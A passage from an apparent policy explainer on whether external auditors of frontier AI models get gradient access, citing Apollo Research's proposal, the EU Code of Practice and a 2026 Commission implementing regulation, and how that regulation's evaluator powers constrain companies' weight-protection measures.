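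Apollo Research doesn't include gradients in its minimum list, but it argues that external evaluators should get the same kinds of access as a company's own evaluators, or something equivalent, unless the company can show that this is unnecessary. Under that rule, a company that used gradients in its internal safety tests would normally have to offer them to external evaluators. Apollo Research expects sensitive work of this kind to be done in isolated environments and leaves the technical details to future research.

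There is little public evidence about what companies provide to auditors. The proposals and pilots from 2026 don't make clear whether any developer has given an outside auditor weight gradients from a closed frontier model.

European rules go furthest. Besides naming gradients, the Code of Practice tells companies to consider the security risks of deeper access and take suitable precautions, but it doesn't prescribe a method for sharing gradients safely. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect this summer, covers evaluations by the European Commission or by independent experts it appoints. The regulation doesn't mention gradients, but it allows the Commission to request the weights, the source code, permission to inspect and modify the system's state while the model runs, and any access that the company's employees have.

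These powers would make several of the defences above hard to use against the Commission's evaluators. Companies must not impose technical constraints that materially impede an appropriate evaluation, which could rule out heavy noise or a low limit on queries. The European Commission may also require a company to turn off logging of the evaluators' activity if this is necessary to keep the evaluation confidential. The company would then have no record of how many vectors it had released. Protecting the weights would depend more on the experts' security, and the regulation requires them to maintain security protocols and keep what they learn confidential.
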